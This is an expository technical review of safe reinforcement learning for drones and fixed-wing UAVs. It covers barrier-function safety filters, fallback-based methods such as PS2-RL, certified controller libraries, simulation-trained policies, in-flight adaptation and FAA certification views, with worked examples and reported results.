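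A safety filter can interfere with a learner that corrects for model errors. When the filter overrides a command, the aircraft does not respond as the model predicts. The learner may treat the difference as a model error and try to compensate, which makes the filter intervene even more.

In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) use a conventional controller, based on an approximate model, to keep a simulated fixed-wing aircraft stable. The learned policy only updates 12 estimates of how the aircraft differs from that model, and the controller uses them to adjust its commands. The estimates can change in flight even if the policy is frozen, so the aircraft can adapt without trying random actions.

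To separate the learner from the filter, they changed the reference motion against which the learner measures its errors. Whenever the filter alters a command, the controller calculates the effect of that change and adds it to the reference motion. The filter's corrections then cancel out of the error, leaving only the real model error.

The filter uses barrier functions to keep roll and pitch within 30 degrees and to limit turning rates. An observer estimates the disturbance during flight, so the filter's margin only has to cover the error in that estimate. This error eventually shrinks to at most the disturbance's fastest rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the disturbance changes by no more than 1 rad/s² each second and the gain is 10 per second, the remaining error is at most 0.1 rad/s². The method therefore assumes known limits on the disturbance and its rate of change.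 It also assumes that the control surfaces can cancel the disturbance directly and that another controller keeps variables such as airspeed stable.

Raguse and colleagues trained the policy for 130 million steps and report one test scenario with changes in course, altitude and speed. The conventional controller alone exceeded the roll limit and followed the pitch commands poorly. With the learned correction and the filter, the aircraft followed its commands accurately except when doing so would have broken a limit. When the researchers left out the change to the reference motion, the estimates grew until they reached their maximum allowed values. Raguse and colleagues do not state whether the filter was on during training, so their evidence concerns safe operation more than safe exploration.

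### Training with a filter and flying without it

A safety filter takes more computation as a team of drones grows, because every pair of drones needs its own condition, and the number of pairs rises from three for three drones to 190 for twenty. In Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, the filter for twenty drones took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available. It also required every drone's position and proposed command. The researchers therefore wanted to use the filter during training and remove it before flight.

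A standard off-policy learner that had trained behind a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes without it. The filter had corrected the unsafe actions the learner proposed so often that the learner overestimated their value. The filter had also kept the drones out of near-collisions, so the learner had no training data on how to escape one.

Gadipudi and colleagues change training in two ways. The policy learns only from the safe commands that the drones carried out, not from the proposals the filter rejected. The researchers also generate artificial states in which drones are about to hit each other or an obstacle, calculate what the filter would do there, and train the policy to copy it. No drone has to enter these states, so this extra training causes no collisions.

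They also prove a bound on how much copying errors can reduce safety. Let ν be the largest amount by which the policy lets a gap close faster than the filter would allow, and let α be the barrier constant. Then h never falls below −ν/α. With their values of α = 3 per second and a margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles, a drone cannot hit an obstacle if ν stays below 0.225 metres per second. This bound is useful only for drones that can change velocity instantly. For drones controlled through acceleration, the corresponding bound has an extra term that can use up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests instead. The proof that training is collision-free also assumes instant velocity changes, though no training run had a collision under either model.

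In 1,800 simulated test episodes with one or three drones, policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions with the filter off. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes when three drones had to pass four obstacles, because they cut corners in narrow gaps. For the policy that learned only from executed commands, the artificial states reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 8% to 0% on the hardest training task, and from 100% to 7% when the researchers increased the team from three drones to sixteen.

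The researchers then flew teams of three and five Crazyflies without a filter. The drones stayed at a fixed height, and a ground computer ran the policies using motion-capture positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. The smallest distance between two drones' centres in these flights was 18 centimetres, and their propellers would have touched at 13 centimetres.

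## How much performance does a safety guarantee cost?

A drone that must stay under a ceiling loses some performance simply because the ceiling is there. A safety guarantee usually costs more than that, because the method that provides it also rules out some flights that would have been safe. This extra loss is conservatism, the gap between the best safe policy and the best policy that the method can certify:

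conservatism = J(best safe policy) − J(best certified policy)

Here J is the return. Every certified policy is safe, so the gap cannot be negative. Yun and colleagues prove for their own method that the gap is zero if the method can certify the best safe policy. A trained policy can also be worse than the best certified one because the learner never found it. A flight test measures the combined loss from conservatism and this failure of learning.

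### Where the loss comes from

A method can certify a region smaller than the one that is actually safe. In the earlier example, the fixed cap on climb speed allows 0.9 metres per second at half a metre below the ceiling, while the braking formula allows 3.1.

Worst-case disturbance bounds shrink the region further, as in the updraught example. With a bound of 5 m/s², the highest recoverable speed at that height falls to 2.2 m/s, so in still air the drone's speed limit is 30% lower than it needs to be.

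A method can also restrict the choice of controllers. A filter that can change only a drone's thrust has to intervene earlier than one that can also tilt the drone.

Kim and colleagues point out that filters with a fallback controller are also conservative because they test whether the fallback could keep the drone safe, even when the drone's own policy would have done so. Suppose a drone flies at 5 metres per second towards a pillar that extends half a metre to each side of its path. The drone can accelerate at 5 m/s² in any direction, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line, which takes 2.5 metres. Model predictive shielding, the switching filter described earlier, checks one step of the policy followed by the fallback, so it makes the drone brake about 2.5 metres from the pillar even if the policy was about to steer around it. Steering would have worked, because moving half a metre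 sideways takes 0.45 seconds, and the drone travels only 2.2 metres forward in that time.

The gatekeeper method reduces this loss by testing longer stretches of the policy before the switch to the fallback. In this case, it would determine that half a second of steering followed by braking is safe and let the policy continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy continue wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where shielding would override it. But the computer has to simulate more flights, and the model has to be accurate for longer.

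### A filter with no long-run cost

In theory, a safety guarantee need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is optimal with a perfect filter achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter replaces an action with a safe one whenever the action would take the vehicle out of the largest control-invariant set within the limits, and leaves all other actions unchanged. The learner can therefore still carry out the best safe policy. For the drone under the ceiling, the braking formula describes this largest set, but the speed cap does not.

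The theorem concerns the performance a learner eventually reaches, not the number of flights it needs. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, but nobody can compute one for most aircraft. Oh and colleagues used approximations in their experiments with a simulated wheeled robot. They first trained a fallback in a simulator, along with a network that estimates whether a state is safe. One filter relied on the network's estimate, and the other simulated the fallback to check that it would bring the robot to a stop.

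The filter that simulated the fallback allowed no violations while the robot learned two tasks, with five random seeds each. The final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners. The filter that relied on the network allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered learners had. These counts exclude any violations during the fallback's earlier training. Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, the robot could also stay safe by stopping.

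A flawed test can easily understate how much performance is lost to a safety guarantee, as one withdrawn result shows. Earlier versions of *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported "formal pointwise safety at no cost in performance" for a barrier filter, along with 96.8% fewer violations on a quadrotor task. The researchers later found that the simulator had started flights outside the angle limit and that the drone's assigned path broke the speed limit on 41% of its steps. In the corrected test, the filter prevented every violation of the limits it covered, but the drone broke other limits on 12.6% of steps. In the current version, the guarantee holds only if the filter never has to relax its limits and the error bound covers the model's real errors.

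### How a fallback can define the safe region

PS2-RL, which Yun and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to make the certified region as large as possible before the learner starts on its task. It uses a backup barrier function, which gets its value from a simulated flight instead of a fixed formula. The computer simulates the fallback for T seconds from the drone's present state and calculates

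h = the smaller of (the smallest margin to any limit during the simulated flight) and (the margin inside the base set at its end)

The base set is a small region, here around hover, where a simple controller can provably keep the drone. If h ≥ 0, the fallback can bring the drone into the base set without breaking a limit. The states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. There is no need to write down its shape or calculate it on a grid, which would be impractical for a quadrotor.

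To test a command, the computer calculates how that command would change the margin at each instant of the simulated fallback flight. Each instant gives one linear inequality, so the quadrotor's two-second fallback flight, at 50 steps a second, gives 101. The base set adds one and the motor limits add eight, for a total of 110. In any state with h ≥ 0, the fallback's own command satisfies all of them, so the filter has at least one acceptable command. The barrier filters that became infeasible in earlier examples lacked this guarantee.

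The inequalities also involve every command that affects the fallback flight, including the turning rates. The turning rates matter because a quadrotor can use its motors to push itself away from a ceiling if it first turns upside down. A level drone rising at 4.5 metres per second needs 1.03 metres to stop if it cuts its thrust. Yun and colleagues' simulated drone can turn at 18 radians per second and produce thrust of four times its weight. With those limits, a drone rising at the same speed needs only 0.72 metres if it turns over with its motors off and then applies full thrust.

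The size of the safe region depends on the fallback. A slow or clumsy fallback fails from many states that a better one could handle, and the method treats those states as unsafe. Simulating a longer fallback flight enlarges the region but adds inequalities. PS2-RL instead uses reinforcement learning to find a better fallback.

### The two phases of PS2-RL

In the first phase, the learner's only task is to reach the base set quickly and safely. If it arrives after N steps without breaking a limit, its score is βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1. Otherwise the score is zero. With β = 0.99, arriving after 50 steps scores 0.61 and after 100 scores 0.37, which rewards the learner for taking the faster route.

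Only the base set and its simple controller need a proof. For the quadrotor, the base set lies around a hover at 2 metres and extends no higher than 2.49 metres. The learned fallback needs no proof because any state from which it fails in simulation is left out of the certified region. A poor fallback therefore makes the method more conservative but not less safe, provided that the model is exact.

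Yun and colleagues compared the learned fallback with a conventional, hand-designed recovery controller. The learned fallback reached the base set in time from 84% of the tested states that matter for the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed controller. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. For a simpler vehicle with three state variables, they could also calculate the largest possible control-invariant set. The learned fallback covered 98% of that set at one chosen speed and with a longer fallback flight.

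In the second phase, the fallback no longer changes and the learner practises the real task. The policy's last layer is a safety filter that enforces the inequalities, so the learning algorithm accounts for the filter's corrections.

### A loop under a 3-metre ceiling

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a vertical loop while turning through a full circle. The loop had a radius of 1.5 metres and took about 2.1 seconds. Its top was at 3.5 metres, half a metre above the ceiling, so no safe policy could follow it exactly.

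Each method was trained with 10 random seeds, and each finished policy was tested in 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if the drone stayed under the ceiling throughout. Several methods use soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular model-free algorithm. The position error is the typical distance from the planned path, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Safe episodes | Position error (m) | Highest point above the ceiling (m) |
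|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 | 1.79 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 70.0% | 10.62 | 2.41 |
| SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 | 0.004 |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 3.71 | 0 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 | 0 |
| PS2-RL with the hand-designed fallback | 100% | 1.34 | 0 |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 | 0 |

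These results suggest that safety and performance don't trade off at a fixed rate. PS2-RL was one of four methods that never broke the limit, and it followed the path most closely of all the methods. The low-penalty policies broke the limit in more than half of their episodes and followed the path less closely than PS2-RL. Among the four methods with no violations, the error ranged from 0.59 to 3.71 metres, so the performance lost to a guarantee depended heavily on how the method provided it.

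The last two rows are the clearest evidence about conservatism because they differ only in the fallback. Replacing the hand-designed fallback with the learned one cut the error by 56%. Both versions were safe in every episode, so the larger error with the hand-designed fallback came from a certified region that was too small.

Part of the planned loop is above the ceiling, so any safe policy must have some error. The minimum is about 0.19 metres, which a drone would achieve by following the loop perfectly up to the ceiling and then staying at the ceiling, directly below the planned path, until the path came back down. At most 0.4 metres of PS2-RL's error is therefore due to conservatism or imperfect learning. The true figure is probably lower, because a real drone could not turn that sharply at the ceiling, and the reward also counted speed and attitude.

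Some of the weaker results are less informative about safety than they seem. The barrier-function filter could act only through thrust, so it could not use the upside-down manoeuvre. Yun and colleagues chose this version because constructing a better barrier function for ten state variables was impractical. The comparison did not include the fourth-order filter described earlier, which also controls torques. Model predictive shielding protected a policy that had been trained without it.

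The task also had no floor, so a drone that fell counted as safe. CPO's error of more than 10 metres, on a loop only 3 metres across, suggests that some of its policies hardly attempted the manoeuvre. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian both had a cost budget of zero, but they enforce it only on average.

The simulated drone moved exactly as the model predicted, with no wind or sensor errors, so the comparison leaves out the performance lost to disturbance bounds. A real aircraft would need extra margins, and Yun and colleagues have not yet flown PS2-RL on one.

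### What a strong penalty achieved

The high-penalty learner had no safety guarantee, but it was nearly as safe as the methods that had one. It lost 1,000 points for each step above the ceiling, compared with 1 point for the low-penalty learner. Even its worst seed was safe in 99.8% of episodes, and it never rose more than 4 millimetres above the ceiling. Its error of 1.14 metres was lower than that of three methods with no violations.

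Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) help explain this in *Safe Value Functions*. They prove that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty is large enough to make the optimal policy safe, and that raising it further does not make that policy worse. In the earlier delivery example, a high penalty kept the drone on the ground because every flight carried some risk of a crash. But under the ceiling, the drone can fly without ever breaking the limit, so a high penalty need not stop it from flying.

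By this reasoning, the extra error of the high-penalty learner probably comes from imperfect learning, because the penalty does not rule out any safe flight. But Massiani and colleagues find that engineers often cannot calculate the smallest penalty that works. They have to pick a value, train the policy and count the violations, and a test with no violations does not prove that the next flight will be safe.

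Yun and colleagues report violations only for finished policies, so their result also leaves out the violations during training that led the learner to avoid the ceiling. The theorem has the same limitation because it describes the optimal policy, not the policies a learner tries before reaching it.

PS2-RL's training also involved violations. The fallback learned from simulated flights that ended when the drone broke a limit. The second phase started from a policy that had already learned to fly the loop without a safety mechanism. In theory, the layer kept the drone under the ceiling throughout the second phase, but only because the dangerous learning had already happened in simulation.

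### The layer has to stay

Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer from the most accurate of the ten PS2-RL policies. The share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. On average, the drone peaked 49 centimetres above the ceiling, almost exactly at the top of the planned loop. The network had learned to follow the loop, and only the safety layer had kept the drone below the ceiling.

A policy that trained without the layer and had it added afterwards was safe in all 1,000 episodes but less accurate. Training with the layer reduced the position error by 45% and the attitude error by 41%. The layer therefore provides the safety by itself, and training with it reduces the loss of performance.

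The aircraft has to carry a computer fast enough to run the layer. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, well within the 20 available, but that was on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre processor far too large for a small drone. Adding two walls to the task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds. The drone again stayed within its limits in every episode, with a position error of 0.74 metres.

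### Choosing only among certified controllers

Engineers can do without a filter by giving the learner only safe options. In three related papers from 2026, the learner chooses among controllers that engineers have certified in advance, and never commands the motors directly. The controllers differ only in their gains. High gains correct a large error quickly, and lower gains give a gentler response near hover.

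Certifying each controller separately does not guarantee safety if the learner can switch between them. Let x be the drone's position error and y its speed error, in suitable units. Suppose controller A always reduces x² + 4y² and controller B always reduces 4x² + y². Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, B could take the drone to x = 0 and y = 1.9, which lowers 4x² + y² from 4 to 3.6. A could then take it to x = 3.6 and y = 0, which lowers x² + 4y² from 14.4 to 13. Both controllers worked as certified, but the position error is now 3.6 times as large as at the start.

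Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, left this gap in their proof, which uses a separate measure for each controller. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, published in September, closes it by requiring one measure for the whole library:

V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z contains 14 errors, including errors in position, speed and acceleration, and the matrix P weights them. Engineers look for a single P with which every controller keeps V from rising above a chosen value ρ. The drone then cannot leave the set of states with V ≤ ρ. Switching controllers changes neither the drone's state nor V, so the learner can switch in any order and at any time. Even completely random exploration is therefore safe from the first decision.

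The proof assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits. "Safe" means only that the errors stay within set bounds, which doesn't account for a wall inside those bounds.

In simulations, the researchers started the drone in states of up to 90% of the permitted V and flew it with fixed, learned and random choices of controller. Consistent with the theory, it stayed inside the certified set in all 700 flights. Tsai and colleagues had earlier tested four policies in 40 simulated flights each, also without a failure. Random choices were safe but inefficient, with an average reward of −2,353 and 987 switches per flight, compared with −1,873 and 27 for the learned policy.

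### What the library gives up

The learner can adjust how firmly the drone follows a path, but it cannot produce new manoeuvres, so the improvement in hovering was small. With a library of 81 sets of gains, the learned policy had a typical position error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 millimetres when the drone used the middle set throughout. This is a reduction of 2.4 millimetres, or 18%.

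In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used a similar library and made the drone keep each choice for a minimum time. The learner picked high gains at the start of the manoeuvre and lower ones near hover, as a human engineer might. They show one representative flight and don't compare the learner with fixed gains, so it is unclear how much the learning helped.

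Requiring a single measure also rules out some useful controllers. The September researchers tried a library with a wider range of gains, in which every controller was stable on its own. They could not find a single quadratic measure that covered them all, so the method could not certify the library, although another kind of proof might. A policy that used this library anyway was safe in every test under normal conditions.

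When sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the wider library's policy was safe in only 2% of flights, while the certified library's policy was safe in all of them. This does not show that the certificate protects against delay, because the proof does not cover it. The wider library also allowed more aggressive control, with position gains up to about 6.6 times the middle value, compared with 2.1 times in the certified library, and high gains often make a system more sensitive to delay. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe.

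The learned policy had less of an advantage when the drone or the weather differed from the model. The drone was supposed to come within 10 centimetres of its target in 3.66 seconds. In a wind of 2 metres per second, fixed gains met this deadline in every flight and the learned policy in 82%. When the drone's mass, inertia and motor strength differed from the model, the learned policy met it in 22.5% of flights and fixed gains in 20%. All of these flights were safe, but the learned policy could choose only from controllers designed for the drone's original mass, and a drone with a new payload needs one that suits its new mass.

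## Can the dangerous learning be done in simulation instead?

Most learned flight policies went through their early trial and error in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and drones trained this way have beaten champion human pilots. Safety in real flight then depends on how closely the simulated aircraft matches the real one. If the match is poor, the real aircraft either flies with a policy that doesn't suit it or has to keep learning in the air.

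### Crash in simulation, then freeze the policy

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers write a simulator from the equations of motion, with estimates of the aircraft's mass, motor strength, drag and delays.
2. Before each simulated flight, the program draws these values at random from chosen ranges. Engineers call this domain randomization.
3. A learning algorithm, often a model-free one, flies the simulated aircraft, crashes it and starts again.
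4. Engineers freeze the policy and load it onto the real aircraft.

If ξ stands for the values drawn in step 2, training looks for the policy π with the highest average return over all the simulated aircraft:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)] over the random draws of ξ

A simulator relies on a model of the aircraft, so engineers still have to know roughly how the aircraft moves, even if the learning algorithm is model-free. With that model, they can run a practically unlimited number of simulated flights. Cesareo and colleagues used a billion steps, which would take 231 days in the air at fifty decisions a second.

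Drone racing shows how far learning in simulation can go, because racing drones fly close to their physical limits. In 2022 Swift, whose controller had learned in simulation, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races (Kaufmann et al., *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). *MonoRace: Winning Champion-Level Drone Racing with Robust Monocular AI* (2026) presents a drone that races with a single camera. According to that paper, neural networks trained with deep reinforcement learning are now the state of the art in autonomous racing, and they increasingly replace systems that plan a path and then track it in separate steps.

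Many research drones fly in arenas where external instruments measure their exact motion, which lets engineers fine-tune the software to the real vehicle. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that doesn't need these measurements. It beat professional pilots in an arena with the instruments and was competitive with a champion in one without them. The opponents differed, so the results don't show how much the instruments helped.

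A race is a weak test of safety, however. A drone that crashes usually loses only that race and harms nobody, so a policy that crashes in one run out of ten can still win.

### The real aircraft must lie within the simulated range

A frozen policy makes an assumption about the flight dynamics, and domain randomization puts that assumption into the ranges in step 2. Suppose a drone is descending at 3 metres per second, and its motors can produce a thrust of twice its normal weight. Extra mass weakens its braking:

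| Extra mass | Strongest braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.81 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 6.54 | 0.69 |
| 31% | 5.14 | 0.88 |

Suppose engineers train a policy on drones with up to 20% extra mass, and the policy cannot detect its own drone's mass. To land all of them safely, it has to start braking 0.69 metres above the ground. An unloaded drone then starts braking 23 centimetres higher than it needs to, which is the same kind of conservatism that a worst-case disturbance bound causes. A drone with 31% extra mass would hit the ground at about 1.4 metres per second.

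Even within the simulated range, training maximises an average, which can hide rare failures. Suppose one simulated drone in a hundred is heavy, and braking late earns each of the others one extra point but makes the heavy one crash, for a penalty of 50 points. Braking late then gains 0.99 points per drone on average and loses 0.5, so training favours a policy that crashes every heavy drone.

The real aircraft's properties must also all fall within the ranges used in simulation. If each of ten properties independently has a 95% chance of falling within its range, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Engineers can widen the ranges, but that makes the policy more cautious and doesn't help with effects the simulator leaves out. The methods described earlier rely on a disturbance bound in a similar way, but they come with a proof of which states stay safe if the bound holds. A policy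 trained on varied simulations has no such proof, only a record of success in the trials it was run on.

Engineers can also fly the real aircraft, use the recordings to correct the simulator, and retrain the policy before its next deployment. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, by Yunfan Ren and colleagues at the University of Zurich, describes this approach as effective but slow, because it requires a lot of data and another round of training whenever the aircraft changes. SOOPER, the method with a cost budget, relies less on the simulator because it uses the simulator-trained policy only as a fallback.

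### Adapting without new trial and error

A policy can be less cautious if it can infer properties of the aircraft it is flying, such as its mass. Suppose a drone's motors push upwards with 15 newtons and the drone accelerates upwards at 5.2 m/s². In still air, its mass must be 1 kilogram. If it accelerates at only 2.7 m/s², its mass could be 1.2 kilograms, but a 1-kilogram drone would accelerate at the same rate if a downdraught reduced its acceleration by 2.5 m/s². Increasing the thrust to 20 newtons separates the two cases, because the heavier drone would accelerate at 6.9 m/s² and the one in the downdraught at 7.7 m/s². Ordinary flight involves many changes of thrust, so a policy can often get this information without trying random commands.

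Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a single policy to do this for many different quadrotors:

1. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different properties.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate "teacher" policy for each one.
3. They trained one "student" policy to imitate all the teachers.

The student is a recurrent network, so it carries an internal record from one decision to the next. This record lets it respond to how the drone has reacted to recent commands, so it can fly a heavy drone differently from a light one. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed in flight. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

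The student policy has only three layers and 2,084 parameters, and it adapts to an unfamiliar quadrotor within milliseconds. A drone without thrust falls half a millimetre in ten milliseconds, so a correction that fast can come before an error becomes dangerous. Eschmann and colleagues tested the policy indoors and outdoors, in wind, with different propellers, and while someone poked the drone.

These tests are good evidence that a fixed policy can handle a wide variety of aircraft. But the 1,000 simulated quadrotors determine what it has learned to recognise. If none of them had a broken rotor, for instance, no teacher could have shown it how to fly with one. The policy also can't widen that range or improve its technique in flight, because its weights do not change. Imitating good teachers does not give it a safe set either, so a separate safety filter would still have to enforce any hard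 limits.

Raguse and colleagues' fixed-wing controller, described earlier, adapts in a related way, by updating 12 estimates of the model's errors while its policy stays frozen. The policy itself may have to change for conditions outside the training range.

### Updating the policy between flights

*Learning on the Fly* (2025) presents a method that changes the policy during deployment but still does the trial and error in simulation. Its simulator combines standard equations of motion with a correction learned from real flight. Every part of the simulator is differentiable, so a computer can calculate directly how a small change in any policy parameter would affect the reward.

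Suppose a drone should be 1 metre higher after one second, and its policy applies a constant upward acceleration u. It rises u/2 metres, and its reward is minus the squared error:

r = −(u/2 − 1)², so dr/du = 1 − u/2

At u = 1, the derivative is 0.5, so increasing the acceleration would raise the reward at a rate of 0.5 per unit. This derivative can be computed from a single simulated flight, whereas standard reinforcement learning has to estimate it by comparing many noisy flights.

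*Learning on the Fly* focuses on resisting disturbances such as wind. Ren and colleagues note that its drones typically fly at only 1 to 2 metres per second and its learned correction covers acceleration but not rotation. Their method, published in February 2026, uses a similar simulator to make a drone fly faster.

### A simple model with a learned correction

Ren and colleagues first train a policy in a simple simulator, without taking detailed measurements of the real drone. This takes only seconds. The real drone then flies along a planned path while a computer repeats four steps:

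1. It records how the drone moves.
2. It trains a neural network to correct the simple model's prediction errors.
3. It improves the policy in a simulator that uses the corrected model.
4. It adjusts how fast the drone should follow the path.

The policy commands a total thrust and three turning rates, and a separate controller on the drone turns these into motor commands. With the correction, the model of the drone's acceleration is

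dv/dt = c·e − g + a_res

where c is the commanded thrust per unit of mass, e is the direction in which the rotors push, g is gravity and a_res is the learned correction. A second correction adjusts the predicted turning rates.

Both corrections depend on the command as well as the state, so they can represent the error caused by a wrong mass, which the error term in Wang and colleagues' method cannot. The network also trains only on recent measurements, so it soon stops using data from before a change in the aircraft.

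The corrected model is still imperfect, and its errors build up over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² shifts the predicted position by 1 centimetre after 0.2 seconds but by 25 centimetres after one second. A learner that trains on long simulated flights can learn a policy that relies on these errors and so works only in the simulator. Ren and colleagues therefore start each simulated flight from the drone's latest measured state and keep it short.

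### How the speed setting works

The drone explores mainly by flying the same path faster. A number α stretches or compresses the time it has to complete the path. Halving α doubles the planned speed and quadruples the planned accelerations. The computer looks for the α that minimises

λ_speed·α + λ_safe·Σ Ψ(E_k − E_limit)

Here E_k is the predicted tracking error at step k, or how far the drone would be from its planned position and attitude. E_limit is a threshold that the designers choose, and the two λ values set the importance of speed and accuracy. The function Ψ is a smooth penalty:

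Ψ(z) = ln(1 + e^(κz))/κ

When the predicted error is well below the threshold, the penalty Ψ is almost flat, so the speed term dominates and α falls. As the error approaches the threshold, the penalty starts to favour slower flight. The computer uses the model to calculate how the last recorded flight would have changed with a slightly different α, because it can't rerun a real flight at another speed.

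Ren and colleagues call the penalty term a barrier, but it doesn't rule out any command, as the barrier functions in earlier sections do. Its slope also never exceeds 1, which limits how strongly it can oppose the speed term. Suppose the calculation covers ten steps, κ is 20 per metre, λ_safe is 1, and raising α by one unit would reduce the error at every step by half a metre. The weight on speed then decides where the drone settles:

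| Weight on speed, λ_speed | Where the predicted error settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 cm below the threshold |
| 4 | 7 cm above the threshold |
| 6 | The penalty cannot stop the speed from rising |

In the last case, only a preset minimum for α would stop the drone from speeding up. On a real drone, the error usually becomes more sensitive to speed as the drone goes faster, which may restore the balance. But the formula alone does not keep the error below the threshold, and the error it uses is itself a prediction.

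### From 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second

In about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second on a straight path flown back and forth, and from 2.2 to 7.2 on a figure-eight. Each update took about 9 seconds, 3 for the model and 6 for the policy, so about eleven updates could fit in that time. The old policy can keep flying the drone during each update.

By the end, the policy was often commanding the highest turning rate allowed, 6 radians per second. To see how much room for improvement was left, Ren and colleagues calculated the fastest possible laps for an ideal drone without delays:

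| | Figure-eight (s) | Straight path (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Real drone after learning | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Ideal drone with the same command limits | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Ideal drone limited only by its rotors | 2.02 | 1.42 |

The real drone was 16% slower on the figure-eight and 54% slower on the straight path than the ideal drone with the same command limits. Ren and colleagues attribute the larger gap to motor delays, air resistance and the sudden reversals at each end of the path. Matching the last row on the figure-eight would require turning rates above 28 radians per second, so the limit on turning rates also reduced performance somewhat.

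The drone also learned to cope with an unknown wind. In a mock inspection, it had to visit three landmarks while a fan blew across its route. After two minutes of training, it completed the mission in 7 seconds instead of 12.

In simulated tests with a wind of 5 metres per second, a single update cut the typical tracking error to about a quarter of the error without the learned correction. The full method then raised its peak speed from 2.6 to 6.8 metres per second over ten updates, while the version without the correction remained at 4.7. Both used the same speed setting, so the difference came from the better model, which kept the tracking error low enough for the drone to speed up further. The tracking error stayed under the threshold of 0.35 metres.

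In another simulated comparison, every version stayed under the threshold, including one that corrected only acceleration, as *Learning on the Fly* does. The full method had the shortest lap time. Ren and colleagues added their speed setting to every version, so the comparison tested the method's parts, not *Learning on the Fly* as published.

### Extra weight and clipped propellers

The tests most relevant to an aircraft in service changed the drone itself. In one, the researchers attached a 60-gram load to the 192-gram drone, which raised its mass by 31%. In another they cut off the tips of its propellers, and in a third they did both. The drone flew the figure-eight in all three tests.

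After each change, the policy at first followed the path badly because it had learned to fly the unmodified drone. A single update of the correction network greatly reduced the tracking error, and the speed setting then let the drone accelerate again. In all three tests, its top speed was lower than the unmodified drone's, as expected for a heavier or weaker vehicle.

A policy designed for the worst load would have to fly cautiously even with no load. Because the drone here updated its policy in flight, it could fly fast when intact and slow down only when damaged, and nobody had to list the possible kinds of damage beforehand. But it had to survive with an unsuitable policy until it had collected enough data for the first update. An update takes about 9 seconds, in which a drone flying at 2 metres per second covers 18 metres. A large tracking error during that time may be harmless in an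 open arena but could cause a collision in a narrow street.

### What the real flights depended on

The flights relied on much more equipment than most drones have in service. A motion-capture system measured the drone's state 100 times a second. A workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, ran the learning and sent commands to the drone 50 times a second. The policy needs only about 0.1 milliseconds per decision, so a small onboard computer could probably run it, but the learning updates need more computing power. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed accurate measurements with little delay, and that fast flight can make a drone's own sensors noisier and slower.

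The learner also started with a policy that could fly the path slowly, which it got from a simulator. The method therefore needed a rough model of the dynamics for the first flight and corrected that model afterwards.

The planned paths had no obstacles close by, and the speed setting does not account for obstacles. It changes when the drone should reach each point, but not the path itself. A tracking error of 35 centimetres could be harmless in open space but make the drone hit a wall if one is close by.

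The threshold also doesn't test whether a state is recoverable. The highest allowed thrust per unit of mass was 25 m/s², which leaves about 23 m/s² for sideways braking while the drone holds its height. Even without counting the time it takes to tilt, the drone needs about 1.2 metres to stop from 7.3 metres per second, compared with 9 centimetres from 2 metres per second. A fixed threshold for the tracking error doesn't account for this 13-fold difference in stopping distance.

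Ren and colleagues do not report a count of crashes or threshold violations across all their training flights, which a test of safe exploration would need. They also note that the model learns only from stable flight, so it captures little about states near the edge of control. They suggest deliberately exploring such states while keeping the drone stable. That would require the kind of protection that barrier functions and fallback controllers provide.

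### How regulators treat aircraft that keep learning

A drone that changes its own policy in service is also hard to certify, because it soon differs from the version that regulators approved. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration builds its approach around the distinction between "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, and "learning AI", which continues to change.

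For learned AI, the developer may collect flight data and train improved versions, but has to demonstrate that each version, including the first, is safe before using it. Ren and colleagues' drone had time for about eleven new versions in 100 seconds. For learning AI, the FAA considers it impossible to check every version, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency suggests new regulations might be necessary, with active monitoring or repeated certification.

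RAPTOR is harder to classify. Its fixed weights fit the definition of learned AI, but the FAA also describes learning AI as an algorithm that adapts in the operational environment. RAPTOR arguably does this, because its policy behaves differently after a few milliseconds on a heavier drone. Its developers could at least test the exact network that will fly, with many different loads, before it enters service.

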